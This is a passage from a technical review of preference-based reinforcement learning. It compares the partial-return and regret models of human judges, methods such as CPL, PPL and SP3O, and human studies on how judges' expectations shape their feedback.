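These results may explain why training that assumes partial return so often works. The analyst learns the reward if judges go by partial return, and a substitute that usually leads to the same behaviour if they go by regret. Knox and colleagues see this as an advantage of the method, because the analyst doesn't have to know how people judge.

Even so, Knox and colleagues answer "No!" in their slides to the question of whether they advise using the learned advantage as a reward. Even with the extra steps, the scores are often arbitrarily biased towards or against finishing. The paper warns against concluding that partial return is safe to trust, especially since developers were relying on this kind of training to make language models safe.

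Another reason for caution is that real judges don't follow regret exactly. The people who judged the delivery van gave the value of its starting position only about half the weight that regret requires. If they judged single moves in the same way, the best score in a state wouldn't be zero even with unlimited data. Suppose a van's position is worth 49 one move from its destination and 48 two moves away. With the weights that fitted those judgements, a round trip between these positions scores about 38, while finishing scores about 23 and happens only once. Treating these scores as rewards would therefore keep the van circling, whereas using them directly would still send it to its destination. The weights came from segments of mostly three moves, so this is only a rough guide, but it favours using the scores directly.

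### When the roads change

Using the scores directly doesn't help if the environment changes, because an advantage describes what was best on the map where the judges watched. Suppose a van at a junction can reach its destination in two moves by the left road or six by the right, and each move costs 1. Both moves on the left road have an advantage of zero. The advantages along the right road add up to −4 because that route takes four extra moves.

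Roadworks then block the end of the left road, so the van stays where it is whenever it tries to drive on. Under the true reward, each attempt earns −1, and the best plan is to take the right road. If the old advantages are used as the reward, each attempt earns 0, so the best plan is to keep pushing against the barrier forever.

Potential-based shaping would be harmless here if it depended on the square the van actually reached. Each failed attempt would still incur a penalty of 1, since the van gains no value by staying in place. But the advantage rewards driving on as if it led to the destination, even when the van no longer gets there. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the advantage a "heavily entangled" reward for this reason.

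Their experiments used demonstrations instead of judgements, but one version of their method also learns the optimal advantage. They compared rewards that could depend on states and actions with rewards that could depend only on states. After learning a reward in one environment, they changed the environment and trained a new policy on the same reward.

| Change | Reward for states and actions | Reward for states only |
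|---|---|---|
| New transitions in small random environments | Barely better than random | Optimal |
| A moved wall in a maze | Encouraged the old path, now blocked | Consistently reached the goal |
| Two disabled legs on a four-legged robot | Failed to move forward | Crawled forward on its hind legs |

The robot in the last row scored about 130 with the state-only reward, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward, so the transfer was far from perfect. These results are still good evidence that learned advantages can fail in new environments. Knox and colleagues tested theirs only in the environments that the judgements came from, where this weakness can't appear.

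A reward that depends only on states can't represent, for example, a passenger's dislike of sharp braking, which depends on the driver's action. Fu and colleagues' guarantee also covers the reward only up to a constant, and in tasks of varying length that constant could bring back the bias about finishing.

Observing people in several environments can also help. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with demonstrations from each available environment, then choose the environments that would most reduce their uncertainty about the reward. They needed considerably fewer demonstrations this way. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers drivers who give demonstrations on a test track for a car that will use city streets. It notes that the analyst must first choose one of the many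 rewards that fit the demonstrations, and recommends taking the new environment into account while learning from the old one. With judges, the analyst can fit the reward itself under the regret model, as in the delivery van experiment, but this requires much more computation.

Some recent methods avoid learning a reward. *SP3O* uses judgements of segments to estimate directly how to improve a policy. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) trains systems under both preference models, learning a reward in the usual way for partial return and using contrastive preference learning for regret. Contrastive preference learning expresses the advantage through the policy's action probabilities, so it learns the policy directly.

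Lin and Brown wanted to transfer safe habits from many people's judgements to new tasks. Adding a reward learned from those judgements to the new task's reward worked poorly, because the results depended heavily on the weight given to each reward. The learned reward also included the judges' old goals, especially when most judgements came from people with the same goal. Learning a set of skills from the judgements and training a second policy to combine them kept the system safer. But Lin and Brown define a new task by its reward, so their results don't show whether such skills would get a van past a blocked road.

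## Robot arms: judgements of behaviour from policies of mixed quality

When people judge by regret, taking the action with the highest learned advantage is safer than treating the advantages as rewards. A computer can score every move on a small grid and pick the best one, but a robot arm can move in infinitely many ways at each moment, so finding its highest-scoring movement is hard. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem in *Contrastive Preference Learning* (CPL) by fitting the arm's policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate model of rewards or advantages.

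### From advantages to probabilities

CPL relies on a bonus for unpredictable behaviour, like the one in Kang's derivation of the logistic rule. At each step the policy $\pi$ earns the reward plus $-\alpha \ln \pi(a \mid s)$, which is larger for actions that it rarely takes. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus, and $Q$ and $V$ now include future bonuses. In each state, the optimal policy has the probabilities that maximise

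$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\big[Q(s,a) - \alpha \ln \pi(a \mid s)\big].$$

At the maximum, the bracket is the same for every action, because otherwise shifting a little probability to an action with a higher bracket would raise the total. The total is $V(s)$, and it is an average of the brackets, so each bracket must equal $V(s)$. Writing $\pi^*$ for the optimal policy and rearranging gives

$$\alpha \ln \pi^*(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s) = A(s,a).$$

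The optimal advantage of an action is therefore a constant times the logarithm of its probability. With $\alpha = 1$, this is the formula Rust used to describe Harold Zurcher's decisions about bus engines. Here it describes the policy that the analyst wants to train.

Suppose an arm can finish a task with either of two grips, worth 9 and 8, and $\alpha = 1$. The optimal policy uses the better grip 73% of the time. The advantages are $\ln 0.73 = -0.31$ and $\ln 0.27 = -1.31$, which differ by 1, as the grips' values do. Unlike in earlier sections, the better grip's advantage is below zero. If ten grips were equally good, each would have an advantage of $\ln 0.1 = -2.3$, although none is a mistake. Hejna and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1 in their robot-arm tests, which reduces this penalty to 0.23.

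To learn the policy, the analyst replaces the advantages in the regret model with these logarithms. For a preferred segment $\sigma^+$ and a rejected segment $\sigma^-$, the loss is

$$-\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[S(\sigma^+) - S(\sigma^-)]}}, \qquad S(\sigma) = \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and no discounting, $e^{S(\sigma)}$ is the product of the probabilities the policy gives to the actions in the segment. If the policy gives the preferred segment's two actions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, the product is 0.2. If it gives the rejected segment's actions 0.5 and 0.1, the product is 0.05. The predicted probability of the judge's choice is then $0.2/(0.2 + 0.05)$, or 80%.

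For the robot arms, Hejna and colleagues used policies that vary randomly around a central movement in each state, with a fixed spread. Apart from constants, the logarithm of a recorded movement's probability is then the negative of its squared distance from the central movement. Training shifts the central movements towards those in preferred segments and away from those in rejected ones.

Using probabilities also rules out the constant error that kept the van driving back and forth. Adding 1.5 to every log-probability would make the probabilities sum to about 4.5, but a policy's probabilities must sum to 1. Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the optimal policy if it has unlimited comparisons from judges who follow the regret model.

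With limited data, many policies can fit the judgements equally well. Suppose judges compare only two of three possible grips and are evenly divided. A policy that uses each of the two half the time fits their choices, but so does one that uses each 10% of the time and the third grip, which nobody has judged, 80% of the time. To discourage policies like the second, Hejna and colleagues multiply the rejected segment's score by a number below 1, such as 0.5. With $\alpha = 1$, the loss is then 0.88 for the first policy and 1.43 for the second, so training favours actions that appear in the data.

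### CPL's results

The main tests used six tasks from MetaWorld, a collection of simulated jobs for a robot arm, such as picking an object out of a bin or opening a drawer. For each task, Hejna and colleagues recorded 2,500 attempts by a policy meant to succeed about half the time, though the actual success rates ranged from 16% to 60%. They then cut the recordings into 64-step segments.

The researchers computed the comparisons between these segments instead of asking people to make them. They trained another policy until it always succeeded, along with a critic, a neural network that estimates the values of states and actions. They calculated each segment's regret from its rewards and the critic's estimates of the optimal values of its first and last states. Other ways of calculating the regret should in theory have given the same answer, but in practice they gave different ones. Even these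 computed comparisons therefore followed the regret model only approximately.

The main competing method, P-IQL, learns a reward by assuming partial return and then trains a policy on it by reinforcement learning. With labels based on regret, this means treating learned advantages as rewards, the mistake examined in the last section. When each segment appeared in only one comparison, CPL did better than earlier methods on five of the six tasks. When the policies used camera images, CPL and P-IQL performed about equally well with these sparse comparisons. When the researchers compared every pair of segments, CPL beat P-IQL on four tasks and tied on one. CPL also trained about 1.6 times as fast, with less than a quarter of the parameters.

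A smaller test used 100 or 500 human judgements of simulated walking and hopping robots. The researchers first trained a model to predict these judgements, then used it to label many more pairs. CPL scored higher than P-IQL on three of four datasets, including one with a hopping robot (109 against 89), but lower on the fourth, which had a walking robot (48 against 72). Hejna and colleagues suggest that those judgements may not have followed the regret model, because one person made them using rules planned in advance.

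Later work still refers to CPL. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), for instance, describes it as a way to learn from preferences without a reward model.

### The objection about who produced the behaviour

CPL gives a segment the same score whichever policy produced it. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, argue that this treats all the data as if it came from an optimal policy. Real datasets contain segments from both good and bad policies.

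The resulting error, which Cho and colleagues call likelihood mismatch, is to attribute differences between policies to chance in the environment. In their example, an arm can move to either of two positions. A recording of a poor policy makes the second position look better, with a score of +10, while a recording of the optimal policy makes the first look better, with a score of +20. A learner that knows which policy made each recording can see why the recordings differ. Without that information, they say, the learner assumes that one policy made both, concludes that the same position leads to good or bad results by luck, and may learn to prefer the wrong position.

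However, segment regret can often explain both preferences without any policy labels. Suppose the best possible total is 20 from the first position and 10 from the second, and the poor policy gets only 4 from the first because it fumbles there.

| Recording | Points | Advantage of first move | Advantage of later moves | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the first position, then no mistakes | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
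| To the first position, then a fumble | 4 | 0 | −16 | −16 |
| To the second position, then no mistakes | 10 | −10 | 0 | −10 |

A judge who compares recordings by regret will prefer the one in which the arm moves to the second position to the one with the fumble, and the flawless one to both. CPL can fit all these preferences with one policy that moves to the first position and rarely fumbles. This does not require assuming that the environment is random, because regret penalises the fumble itself, not the move before it.

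The difficulty arises when the recording ends before the fumble. If the judge expects the poor policy to fumble and therefore marks down its first move, CPL will learn that moving to the first position is a mistake. So the objection depends on whether judges consider what a policy would do after the recording ends.

### Policy-labelled regret

Cho and colleagues propose a score for judges who do. Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ and then following the behaviour policy $\pi$, while $V$ and $Q$ without a superscript remain the optimal values. Policy-labelled regret is

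$$V(s) - Q^\pi(s,a) = \big[V(s) - Q(s,a)\big] + \big[Q(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

The first bracket is what the action itself loses, which is $-\alpha \ln \pi^*(a \mid s)$ by the formula above. The second is what the policy will lose afterwards. Since the action is the same in both terms of the second bracket, any loss starts in the next state $s'$. The optimal value of that state equals $Q(s',a') - \alpha \ln \pi^*(a' \mid s')$ for every action $a'$, so it also equals the average of this expression over the behaviour policy's actions. The behaviour policy's own value is the average of $Q^\pi(s',a') - \alpha \ln \pi(a' \mid s')$. Subtracting gives

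$$V(s') - V^\pi(s') = \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\ln \frac{\pi(a' \mid s')}{\pi^*(a' \mid s')}\right] + \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[Q(s',a') - Q^\pi(s',a')\big].$$

The first average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the behaviour policy to the optimal one, written $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. It is zero when the two policies choose actions with the same probabilities, and positive otherwise. The second average is the same kind of difference as before, one step later. Repeating the calculation for every later step gives

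$$-\text{regret} = \alpha \Big(\ln \pi^*(a \mid s) - \mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_{l \ge 1} \gamma^l D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_l) \,\|\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid s_l)\big)\Big).$$

The logarithm is CPL's score. The sum is a penalty for how differently the behaviour policy would act later on.

Suppose an arm reaches for a cup and then chooses a firm or a loose grip, with $\alpha = 1$ and no discounting. The optimal policy makes this reach with probability 0.9 and then uses the firm grip 90% of the time. The behaviour policy uses each grip half the time. The divergence at the choice of grip is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.1)$, or about 0.51. CPL scores the reach at $\ln 0.9 = -0.11$, while policy-labelled regret scores it at −0.62.

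PPL, the method built on this score, replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained. Each comparison then moves that policy towards the one that produced the preferred segment and away from the one that produced the rejected segment. Estimating the penalty exactly would require rerunning the behaviour policies from every step, so Cho and colleagues average over the next few steps of the segment instead. If they look zero steps ahead, PPL becomes CPL. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* applies the same split to text.

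### A good first move by a careless arm

A simple case shows what each score requires of a judge. Two arms make the same movement towards a cup, the best one available. One arm has a careful policy that will complete the task perfectly, while the other has a careless policy that will later lose 5 points by knocking the cup over. The recording stops after the first movement. Without the bonus for randomness, the optimal advantage is 0 for both arms, but negated policy-labelled regret is 0 for the careful arm and −5 for the careless one.

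The two recordings are identical, so a judge who has only the recordings has no reason to prefer either. Optimal advantage predicts an even split. Policy-labelled regret predicts that judges will choose the careful arm 99% of the time, which could happen only if they knew something about the policies that these recordings don't show. They might have watched the careless arm before or been told about it. In longer recordings, an unsteady movement might also reveal which arm is careless.

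Judges therefore need to know more under policy-labelled regret than under segment regret. They must know how this particular policy would continue, as well as the best possible behaviour.

The case also shows why CPL doesn't need to assume an optimal actor. The term $Q(s,a)$ sets a standard for judging the action, regardless of who took it or what they did next. Similarly, a chess commentator can use a computer to find a player's blunders without assuming that the player is as good as the computer. CPL's theorem assumes only that judges follow optimal advantage, and CPL's data came from policies that often failed. In the slides for their paper, Cho and colleagues nevertheless say that CPL's score "assumes all data comes from π∗". The two scores are equal when the behaviour policy is optimal, because the penalty is then zero, but CPL's theorem doesn't require that policy to be optimal.

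The optimal-advantage score is also more useful here for a system that is learning how to act, because the first movement was right and the system should learn to make it. A score of −5 is harmless if the analyst knows which policy made the recording and can attribute the 5 points to that policy's later behaviour. But if judges actually go by optimal advantage, this correction adjusts for something that never affected their choices.

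Policy-labelled regret can also count one mistake several times. If an arm makes two perfect moves and then loses 5 points on the third, each of the three moves has a regret of 5, because the regret of the first two includes the later loss. The segment's total is 15, although the arm lost only 5. Averaging over a few future steps, as PPL does in practice, reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

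### Tests on mixed data

Cho and colleagues tested PPL on the same six MetaWorld tasks. They recorded policies that succeeded about 50% of the time and, for the mixed datasets, added recordings of policies that succeeded about 20% of the time. The table shows how often the arms succeeded after training on mixed data in which each segment appeared in one comparison. Imitation here means copying the preferred segments without learning from the rejected ones.

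| Task | Imitation | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin picking | 12.2% | 48.0% | 18.0% | 83.8% |
| Button press | 63.7% | 71.0% | 50.8% | 83.5% |
| Door opening | 17.8% | 44.1% | 18.5% | 34.3% |
| Drawer opening | 38.7% | 47.5% | 32.1% | 60.8% |
| Plate slide | 70.7% | 72.0% | 67.3% | 71.2% |
| Sweep into a hole | 60.7% | 64.3% | 55.5% | 63.3% |

PPL did best on three tasks by wide margins. P-IQL did best on the other three, clearly on door opening and narrowly on the other two. CPL did worse than imitation on four of the six tasks. Across all four types of dataset (one policy or mixed, with many comparisons or few), PPL beat CPL in 22 of 24 tests and P-IQL in 14. PPL used about 6% as many parameters as P-IQL.

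PPL was outperformed at door opening in every dataset. Its arms collected the highest total reward but often failed to open the door, which Cho and colleagues attribute to a badly designed reward. The labels came from a critic trained on that reward, so PPL may have learned the preferences in the labels even though they were not what the designers wanted.

We can learn little from these results about how people judge, because all the labels came from a trained critic's estimates of regret. Cho and colleagues followed CPL's labelling procedure, with some changes described below. That procedure uses the rewards in a segment and the optimal values of its first and last states, and does not depend on the behaviour policy. Apart from errors in the critic, the labels therefore apparently followed CPL's choice model, but CPL still performed worse than PPL. PPL's advantage must come from something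 other than a more accurate model of the judgements.

Comparing the datasets helps to locate that source. The next table shows success rates averaged over the six tasks, again with one comparison per segment. The first row shows results from Cho and colleagues, who ran both methods on the data Hejna and colleagues had used.

| Data | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hejna and colleagues' data, one policy per task | – | 62% | 63% |
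| Cho and colleagues' data, one policy per task | 69% | 51% | 72% |
| Cho and colleagues' data, mixed policies | 58% | 40% | 66% |

The methods performed about equally on the original data (Hejna and colleagues' own runs of CPL averaged 68%). On the new data, PPL led CPL by 21 points when a single policy had made all the recordings, and mixing policies widened the gap by only about 5 points. Most of CPL's poor performance therefore came from something other than mixed policies.

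The new data differed in at least two other ways. Hejna and colleagues had cut the steps after a success so that successful behaviour would not dominate the segments, but Cho and colleagues kept them. Cho and colleagues also did not retrain the critic on all the recordings, so they warn that their labels may be noisier. They seem to have trained CPL on the new data without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Hejna and colleagues had found that dropout helped every method they tried.

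Mixing lowered PPL's average by about 6 points, compared with 11 for both CPL and P-IQL. This is modest evidence that policy labels help with mixed data.

### Guessed policy labels

Analysts often don't know which policies produced old recordings. Cho and colleagues therefore tested a version of PPL that assumes each segment came from a policy that always takes exactly the recorded actions. This version did only slightly worse than PPL with the true labels on data from a single policy, but much worse on mixed data.

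The first of these findings weakens the case for policy labels more than it first appears. With guessed labels, the score of each action is its log-probability plus the average log-probability of the next few actions in the segment. With a ten-step lookahead, the first action counts once, the sixth counts one and a half times, and every action from the eleventh onwards counts twice. This is CPL's score with more weight on later actions. It uses no more information about the behaviour policy than CPL does, yet it accounts for most of PPL's lead on single-policy data. A fair test would compare PPL with a version of CPL that has the same weights or a larger $\alpha$.

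The drop on mixed data is better evidence for the labels, since the two versions differ only in the true labels. It shows that labels can help a system learn from a critic's judgements, but not that people mark down a good action because of what the policy would do next.

The true labels are easy to obtain when a system collects comparisons of its own behaviour during training. In a test of this kind on five MetaWorld tasks, the system always compared its latest policy with one of its 25 previous policies, so the policy behind every segment was known. PPL performed about as well as PEBBLE, an established method that learns a reward, and used under a tenth as many parameters.

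### Judging how the current policy would continue

*SP3O*, a method from August 2026, also uses the value of the policy behind a segment but does not compare it with optimal behaviour. For a segment of $L$ steps, its score is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{L-1} \gamma^{k-1} r(s_k,a_k) + \gamma^{L-1}\big[Q^{\pi}(s_L,a_L) + \xi\big],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy that produced the segment and $\xi$ is the judge's error in predicting how it will do from the last step onwards. The judge adds up the rewards she sees and then estimates what the same policy would collect if it carried on.

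This model lies between partial return and regret, because the judge looks ahead but only has to imagine the behaviour she has just watched continuing. That is probably easier than working out the best behaviour when people can't do the task well themselves.

For the two arms reaching for a cup, suppose that perfect behaviour earns 20 points, all of them after the first movement.

| Score of the first movement | Careful arm | Careless arm | What the judge must know about the future |
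|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Optimal advantage | 0 | 0 | The best possible behaviour |
| Negated policy-labelled regret | 0 | −5 | The best possible behaviour and how this arm will continue |
| SP3O | 20 | 15 | How this arm will continue |

SP3O would have the same difficulty as policy-labelled regret if someone asked a judge to compare these arms. In practice the difficulty never arises, because all the segments in each round of training come from a single policy. The judge has only one policy to learn about, and the analyst knows which one it is.

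The score also leaves out the value of the first state, which the delivery van's judges partly allowed for. An arm that starts next to its target gets credit for a lucky start. Since both segments come from the same collection of recordings, this luck adds noise but favours neither on average. The paper proves that when the policy being trained is the one that made the recordings, comparing segments gives the same direction of improvement as comparing complete trajectories.

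To find this direction, the system collects several votes on each pair of segments and converts the vote share into a difference in scores using the inverse of the logistic function. A 73% majority, for example, gives a difference of 1. The system then makes the actions in the higher-scoring segment more likely, in proportion to the difference.

Segments can be too short or too long. In a short segment, most of the score comes from the judge's prediction, so errors in that prediction matter more. The score of a long segment depends less on prediction, but judges can get through fewer long segments in the same time, and each total varies more. In a test with a simulated running robot, the best segment length increased with the number of steps the judges could watch.

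The main experiments compared SP3O with three other methods that don't use a reward model, on three simulated bodies that had to run or swim. On the longest tasks, SP3O did best for each body with at least one of the segment lengths tried. The judges were again simulated, and cast 50 votes on each pair. For the prediction in the score, they used the reward that the arm or body actually collected in the rest of the recording. A real judge would have to guess this reward, and few projects could afford 50 opinions on every pair.

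In another experiment, the researchers trained a language model to write less toxic text, with single sentences as the segments. SP3O did better than one rival and about as well as another. With longer passages, it learned faster, while its rivals slowed down. But a toxicity detector judged each sentence on its own, without predicting what would follow, so this experiment doesn't test SP3O's model of judges. Neither experiment included CPL or PPL.

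### When the policy should count

The choice between these scores depends partly on how long the analyst wants to use the judgements. In Cho and colleagues' example, a judge who imagines the poor policy continuing will prefer the second position, where it gets 10 points. This judgement is useful while the policy is poor, since the policy would only fumble in the first position, but it is wrong once the policy has learned not to fumble. SP3O therefore needs new judgements throughout training, which its developers list as a limitation. Judgements by optimal advantage stay valid as the policy improves, provided that the judges know what optimal behaviour is.

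An analyst who learns a reward from a judge's choices may not need to know which policy she imagines continuing after each segment. In Marklund and Van Roy's bootstrapped-return model, it can be any policy, good or bad. The policy she imagines changes the recovered reward only by a constant, which does no harm in the endless tasks that their theorem covers. But the theorem requires her to imagine the same policy after every segment. If she expects the careful arm to continue carefully and the careless arm carelessly, the guarantee no longer holds, and a record of which policy made each segment could help to explain her choices.

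Such a record takes almost no effort to keep, and analysts could use it to find out whether they need it. They could show judges the same short recording twice, telling them once that a reliable policy made it and once that an unreliable one did. If the judgements are the same, optimal advantage remains a plausible model. If judges rate the recording lower when told that the unreliable policy made it, optimal advantage can't explain the difference, because the recorded actions are identical.

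## Human judges: what changes the rule they judge by

Nobody seems to have run exactly this test, in which judges see one recording with different labels, but two experiments with human participants come close. In the older one, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues asked online workers to train a virtual dog (*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, 2017).

### Training a virtual dog

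The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. Participants first learned whether their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and watched examples. A bad dog walked straight across the green squares, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest path that avoided them. After every step, participants moved a slider between −50 and 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

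Each participant trained the dog for three runs. The researchers had programmed its behaviour in advance, so participants' feedback didn't change it. In the first two runs the dog was bad, alright or good, depending on the participant's group, but in the third it was always alright. The first step of the third run was therefore the same for everyone, and only the dog's earlier behaviour differed.

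MacGlashan and colleagues model the feedback as an advantage under the learner's current policy $\pi$:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

As with the robot arms, $V^\pi$ and $Q^\pi$ assume that the learner keeps acting as it does now, so this advantage compares an action with the learner's usual behaviour rather than with perfect behaviour.

Suppose crossing the green is worth 2 points, the detour 6 and the best path 8, and participants expect the dog to finish the route it has started. The table compares the predictions for the first step of the detour with participants' average feedback.

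| Dog's earlier behaviour | Advantage over its habits | Optimal advantage | Average feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 4 | −2 | 9.8 |
| Alright | 0 | −2 | −18.3 |
| Good | −2 | −2 | −10.8 |

Participants rewarded the step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. The feedback for the previously bad dog differed significantly from the feedback for each of the others, so participants did not judge the step by a fixed standard. Tiredness might explain the earlier finding that trainers give less praise as a learner improves, but it can't explain why some participants punished a step that others rewarded.

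The model fits the other two groups less well. A dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage of zero, but participants clearly punished it. Under the model, they should also have punished the previously good dog most, but the difference between these two groups was not significant. Perhaps people compare a learner with both its past behaviour and the behaviour they want, or they lost patience with a dog that had ignored two runs of feedback.

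Even the praise for the improving dog fits only with an extra assumption. $Q^\pi$ is calculated as if the dog returns to its old habits after the step. A bad dog that stepped aside and then crossed the green anyway would only have wasted time, so the step's advantage would be negative. Participants probably assumed that the step showed the dog had changed.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that learning systems should use this kind of feedback, because good animal trainers give it deliberately, rewarding a mediocre action while it is an improvement and punishing it later. An older method, TAMER, treats feedback as an estimate of how good the action is. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a robot to stay still near a ball by praising it many times in quick succession. When they later praised it only once for staying, the estimate fell and the robot drove off. Their own algorithm,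 COACH, avoids this because it makes an action more likely after any praise and less likely after any punishment.

With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, although the trainer was one of the researchers. Shah, Halpern and colleagues later found that COACH can behave sub-optimally even when the feedback is an advantage value, and proved that a modified version converges (*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, 2021).

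The dog experiment has limited implications for comparing segments. If two one-step segments start in the same state and come from the same learner, $V^\pi(s)$ is the same for both and cancels. In the example, the detour is 4 points better than the green squares and 2 worse than the best path, whatever the dog did before. So the history that turned praise into punishment should not change the ranking.

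A learner's history could matter if a judge compared different learners. The model predicts that she would prefer the detour by the previously bad dog to the same detour by the previously good one. Policy-labelled regret predicts the opposite if the dogs return to their habits, because the good dog would then do better. The experiment therefore shows that the learner's policy can affect feedback, but it doesn't support policy-labelled regret.

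Some apparent noise may also come from changes in the standard people judge by. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), 50 people gave continuous feedback to systems learning three simple games, and scored nearly identical behaviour very differently at different times. The paper treats this as inconsistency, but some of it may be a change in what the evaluators expected. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish the two.

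### Beliefs about what a car can do

The second experiment used comparisons. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) suggest that judges score each action by its advantage under the policy they expect the system to follow after training. Someone who expects a perfect driver may prefer a short road along a cliff, while someone who expects mistakes will prefer a longer road inland.

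The researchers recruited 259 people to compare videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car obey the law and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. Everyone then judged 15 pairs. Both videos in a pair showed legal driving on the same route, but in one the car drove faster (for example, by overtaking a slow vehicle) and in the other it left more room for error (for example, by staying behind the vehicle).

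After attention checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe video (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the crash would be more cautious about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video.

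This is the most direct evidence so far that expected continuations affect comparisons, but it has two weaknesses. The analysis included only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. Watching a crash may also make people more cautious about driving in general, whatever they think of this car. Dandekar and colleagues asked participants which skills the car still needed, and those who had seen the crash raised more safety concerns. That supports their explanation but doesn't rule out general caution. A third video, in which a human driver crashes a different car, would help separate the two explanations.

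It isn't obvious which continuation judges should imagine. Dandekar and colleagues argue that judges should imagine perfect behaviour if the system can achieve it and there are unlimited, noiseless judgements, and should otherwise have realistic expectations. They tested this with simulated judges on a small grid with cliffs, where the system sometimes moved at random.

| How often the system moved at random | Score if judges assumed it never did | Score if judges knew the true rate |
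|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

Realistic expectations helped when the system was very unreliable but did harm when it made only a few mistakes. Correcting judges' beliefs may therefore help, depending on how limited the system is.

### Fitting the judges to the model

These results make life difficult for an analyst who has to choose one preference model in advance. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues turn the problem round and try to make people judge by the rule that the analyst has already chosen. Their study, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues published in a journal in 2026, covers partial return, segment regret and a third rule, the change in expected return:

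$$\sum_t r_t + V(s_T) - V(s_0).$$

This is the negative of the regret formula without the correction for luck, so it differs from segment regret only when outcomes depend on chance. It measures how much better or worse off the van is at the end of a segment than at the start, counting the rewards on the way.

In the delivery task with tunnels, using a tunnel neither earns nor loses points, so luck changes where the van ends up but not what it collects along the way. Suppose the van's best move is to enter a tunnel with two equally likely exits, from which it can still earn 48 or 32 points. Entering is worth 40 points on average. Partial return and segment regret are both zero whichever exit the van reaches. The change in expected return is 8 for the good exit and −8 for the bad one, so it is the only one of the three rules that depends on luck.

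The change in expected return closely resembles Marklund and Van Roy's bootstrapped return, which uses the judge's own estimate of the future instead of the correct optimal value. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) also assumes that judges add anticipated rewards to the ones they have seen. Neither paper tests this assumption on people.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three interventions:

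- **Displaying the numbers.** The screen showed each segment's partial return or regret, without telling participants to use it.
- **Training.** Participants learned to calculate the "score so far" (partial return) or the "biggest possible final score" (which ranks segments by regret when they start in the same place). They practised on 18 pairs, with feedback on the last 12, and then judged 50 more without help.
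- **Changing the question.** Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", participants saw a question meant to suggest one of the rules.

The next table gives the share of judgements that each target rule predicted correctly. The last column compares how often rewards learned from these judgements led to near-optimal behaviour with how often rewards learned from the control group's judgements did.

| Intervention | Target rule | Judges (intervention, control) | Control | With intervention | Learned rewards |
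|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Partial return | 39, 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| Display | Regret | 43, 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10, 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10, 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Training, then a new task | Partial return | 10, 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| Training, then a new task | Regret | 10, 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
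| Question | Partial return | 9, 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| Question | Regret | 9, 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |
| Question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10, 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | Better |
| Question, with tunnels | Regret | 10, 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

Displaying the numbers strongly affected both rules, but an analyst can display them only if the reward is already known. People also don't always follow the numbers. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared segments of robot movement and were shown each segment's total reward as a guide for close calls. In one kind of comparison, most of them chose the segment with the lower total because the other one looked clumsy or indirect.

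Training worked for both rules when participants stayed with the same task. The final question also named the quantity they had learned to calculate, so the question may explain part of the effect. When participants moved on to the spaceship task, training in partial return still worked but training in regret didn't. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to fatigue. Participants who had learned the regret rule found it harder to concentrate and felt less able to calculate the quantity. There was also less room for improvement, because the control group already agreed with regret 73% of the time.

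The questions had weaker effects. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people significantly towards partial return, though they still paid attention to where the van ended up. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect, with or without tunnels. In the tunnel task, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to suggest the change in expected return. It didn't significantly affect agreement with that rule, but by one measure it significantly increased agreement with regret. Analysts should test a question before relying on it, since it may not have the effect they intended.

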